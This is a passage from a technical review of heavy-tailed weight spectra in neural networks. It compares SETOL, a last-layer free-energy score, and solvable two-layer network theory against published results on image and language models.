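where β sets the scale. If the eigenvalues average 1, the formulas of Wilson and colleagues for its mean and second moment imply a variance of γ × (1 + 2/κ), compared with γ for pure noise. In the rerun of the MiniAlexNet experiment, the spectra closest to noise had an infinite κ, and the three furthest from noise had values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. These values multiply the noise variance by about 1.4, 2.1 and 2,000.

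The distribution fits whole spectra well, but it does not justify treating the tail as a power law. Since κ is positive, p is always above −1, so the power-law factor never falls faster than 1/λ. Alphas of 2 to 4 therefore have to come from the exponential factor, and an alpha fitted to such a spectrum describes only part of a curve whose slope on a log-log plot keeps changing.

Hodgkinson and colleagues argue, against the common view, that something besides the training data contributes to heavy tails, because different designs trained on the same data do not have similar exponents.

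The step from tails to quality is much less secure. They interpret a low κ as a strong built-in bias, which they expect to improve generalisation. The paper's own scaling law for the error points the other way. It concerns ridge regression, linear fitting with a penalty on large weights, on features that follow the model. If the penalty shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−ℓ), the error falls as

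n^(−ℓ(2 + κ/(2γ) − κ/2)).

Because γ is below 1, the error falls faster when κ is larger, meaning the tail is lighter. With γ and ℓ both at 0.5, the error falls as n^(−1.25) for κ = 1 and as n^(−2) for κ = 4. These rates are for a simplified model and are not a direct comparison of two trained networks, but they don't support the claim that heavier tails are better.

### A free energy from the last layer

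Wilson and colleagues start from the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian measure of a model. Here it is the probability of the training labels, given the network's features, averaged over random choices of the final weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and a lower free energy should mean a better model. Computing it normally requires the training data.

To do without the data, they assume that the network interpolates, which means that its final layer W turns the features Φ into the labels Y exactly (ΦW = Y). W must also be the smallest matrix that does so, and there must be more features than outputs. One can then recover what matters about the features from W and Y. The terms that involve only Y are the same for all models trained on one dataset, so they cancel in a comparison. In terms of the eigenvalues λᵢ of WᵀW, the rest is

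F = (r/2) × mean of λᵢ − ½ × mean of ln λᵢ + ½ ln(2π/r),

where r is the strength of the regulariser. The first term penalises large weights. The second penalises eigenvalues close to zero. The best r is one divided by the average eigenvalue, and the formula then becomes

F = 1.42 + ½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean).

The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and they are equal only if all the eigenvalues are the same. The next table applies the formula to four small spectra, including the toy tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

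| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | F minus 1.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.75 | 2.83 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1, 1, 64 | 16.75 | 2.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.01, 2, 4, 8 | 3.50 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The second and third spectra have the same alpha but very different free energies. In the last one, a single tiny eigenvalue raises the free energy from 0.14 to 0.68. Alpha depends only on eigenvalues above its cut-off, so the free energy can easily change while alpha stays the same.

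### How equal eigenvalues fit with heavy tails

If equal eigenvalues are best, a heavy tail should be a bad sign. The theory for the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution leads to the same difficulty. Wilson and colleagues prove that when the average eigenvalue is at its best value, the free energy keeps falling as κ rises and is lowest in the limit where the spectrum is that of pure noise.

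They argue that networks usually cannot reach this limit, because the formula applies only to networks that fit their training data, and random weights generally cannot fit a complicated dataset. Among the networks that fit, the free energy is lowest for the one whose spectrum is closest to the noise law.

On this reading, a heavy tail is an unwanted consequence of fitting the data. That would explain why trained networks have heavier tails than untrained ones. But if two networks fit equally well and have the same average eigenvalue, the one with the lighter tail should be better, which is the opposite of Martin and Mahoney's ranking.

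The paper's terminology makes this hard to see. Its main measure of "heaviness" is h = κ/β, but the average eigenvalue is h/(2γ) (ignoring a small shift at the lower edge), so h measures the scale of the eigenvalues, not the shape of their distribution. When κ rises at a fixed average, the variance falls and the tail becomes lighter. In the Pythia language models, κ rose during training while test error fell, so by the paper's fits the last layer moved towards the noise law as the model improved.

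For image classifiers, the evidence from within training runs is partly circular. In ResNet50 networks trained on small photographs, the free energy followed the test error with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But Wilson and colleagues set r from the average eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error, so the formula's best value of h automatically matches that epoch as long as the fitted distribution has the right average. When they recomputed r at each epoch, which needs no test data, the correlation for these models was very poor. They list the need to tune r afterwards as a limitation. The Pythia results do not have this problem, since both ways of setting r worked.

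### Results for image and language models

Comparisons between finished models are a fairer test, because r comes from each model's own weights. Wilson and colleagues took pretrained ImageNet classifiers from the public library torchvision and computed the rank correlation between each score and accuracy. A negative correlation means the score worked as intended.

| Models | Free energy | Frobenius norm | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
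|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, older weights | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current models without dropout | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The headline figure of −0.71 comes from the second row. The dropout models, including VGG, and the vision transformers are in separate rows because the free energy did not work on them. Dropout may prevent correlations from forming in the last layer, and a vision transformer may not divide cleanly into features and a last layer. These explanations are plausible but were proposed after the result. A user would at least know in advance whether a model belongs to one of these groups.

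The older scores lost their predictive power when the weights changed. Weighted alpha had ranked the older ResNets perfectly, but its correlation was only −0.20 for the current versions, which have been tuned more and which the free energy ranked perfectly. Alpha's correlation had the wrong sign in three of the four rows, so across designs, models with heavier tails tended to be less accurate.

For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six sizes of Pythia, on a test of predicting a passage's last word, and −0.77 across six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, on a harder version of MMLU. With only six models in each series, a random ordering would give a correlation at least this negative about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. The models in each series also differ in size, so their number of weights might rank them just as well.

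The assumptions also suit large language models poorly, since these models often do not fit their training data exactly. Those with more outputs than features also require a second version of the formula, which is not strictly valid for comparing models with different numbers of features. The score may still be useful for language models, but the derivation would not explain why.

Wilson and colleagues also applied the score to hidden layers by treating each layer as if it had to predict random noise. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), every layer's free energy had a correlation above 0.9 with test error after epoch 20, again with r tuned afterwards. In the largest Pythia model, the free energy of most attention matrices that combine queries and keys had a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

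In another experiment, they shuffled all the training labels, so there was no general rule to learn. The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution still fitted the spectrum very well, and once the network had memorised the labels, the free energy followed the test loss closely. So a good fit to this distribution does not show that a network has learned a general rule.

### Two-layer networks with exact solutions

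Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied two kinds of two-layer network in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime*. In the one closer to ordinary practice, each neuron squares its input. Up to a constant, the network's output then depends only on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix S = WᵀW. Training with weight decay amounts to fitting S to the examples with a penalty on the sum of its eigenvalues.

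They assume that the true answers come from a similar network plus random error, and that the eigenvalues of the true S fall as a power of their rank, i^(−s), with s above ½. The number of eigenvalues above λ is then proportional to λ^(−1/s), so the tail has an alpha of 1 + 1/s. With the best weight decay, the error falls with n′, the number of examples per input, as

n′^(−1 + 1/(2s)), which equals n′^(−(3 − α)/2).

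Four times as many examples cut the error to 35% of its value when alpha is 1.5, to 50% when it is 2, and to 71% when it is 2.5. A heavier tail (lower alpha) therefore goes with faster learning, with no special change at 2, because a target concentrated in a few directions takes fewer examples to learn. But alpha here is a property of the task, so it can't be used to rank two networks trained on the same task. Real classifiers can also behave differently, since Meng and Yao found heavier tails when classes overlapped more, which makes a task harder.

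With too little weight decay, the network starts to fit the random errors. According to the formulas, ignoring constant factors, this harmful overfitting starts at about 20 examples per input when s = 1 and there are 1,000 inputs. The error peaks when there are about as many examples per input as there are inputs, and then falls.

A simplified case shows how underfitting and overfitting affect the spectrum. Suppose the training data are one noisy measurement of each entry of S. The best fit is then the noisy matrix with every eigenvalue reduced by a fixed amount, set by the weight decay, and any negative results replaced with zero. If S is 1,000 by 1,000 with true eigenvalues of 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, and the noise has a bulk that ends at 2, about nine of the true eigenvalues are large enough to produce eigenvalues above the bulk in the noisy matrix.

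| Amount subtracted | True eigenvalues left | Noise eigenvalues left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Underfitting |
| 2 | about 9 | 0 | Noise removed, visible signal kept |
| 1 | about 9 | about 195 | Overfitting |

In this example, overfitting adds a block of noise below the tail and does not make the tail heavier. Four times as many measurements would halve the noise, and about 19 true eigenvalues would stand above it instead of nine. The same structure can therefore appear as a few isolated eigenvalues with less data and as a long tail with more, which fits Martin and Mahoney's view of isolated eigenvalues as an intermediate state.

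The general analysis by Defilippis and colleagues likewise splits the error into underfitting, overfitting and approximation, and relates each part to statistics of the weight spectrum. It relies on equations that mathematicians have proved only for fixed ratios of examples to inputs, but its predictions closely matched simulations well outside that setting. A larger limitation is that the analysis covers only a shallow network with one trained layer and artificial data.

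### Where the explanations disagree

The four accounts differ on the best spectrum, on the layers they cover and on what overfitting looks like.

| Explanation | Best spectrum | Layers covered | Sign of overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy updates | None in particular | Any weights trained with noise | None |
| *SETOL* | Alpha of 2 | Every layer, one at a time | Alpha below 2, or correlation traps |
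| Free energy | As close to noise as fitting the data allows | The last layer, others by analogy | Average eigenvalue past its best value |
| Solvable networks | The task's own tail, without leftover noise | One layer | Noise eigenvalues that survive weight decay |

Existing experiments test some of these claims. The shuffling results count against extreme weights as the usual source of heavy-tailed spectra, and the reset experiments count against the formula that multiplies layer qualities. An ideal alpha of 2 is hard to reconcile with the MNIST networks that started from equal singular values, which were accurate but ended with an average alpha of 34. Those networks fit the free-energy account better. But freezing all the singular values at 1, which that account treats as ideal, gave lower accuracy.

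The experiments with shuffled labels fit the solvable networks best, because the memorised answers sat below the singular values that held the general rule.

The clearest conflict is between *SETOL* and the free energy. For two networks that fit their training data equally well and have the same average eigenvalue in the last layer, *SETOL* favours the heavier tail until alpha reaches 2, while the free energy favours the lighter one. The networks from the 2020 prediction contest could help decide between them. Within the contest's sub-groups, heavier tails went with higher accuracy, but that result used an average over all the layers. Computing both scores from the last layer alone, for the contest networks without dropout, would compare them directly.
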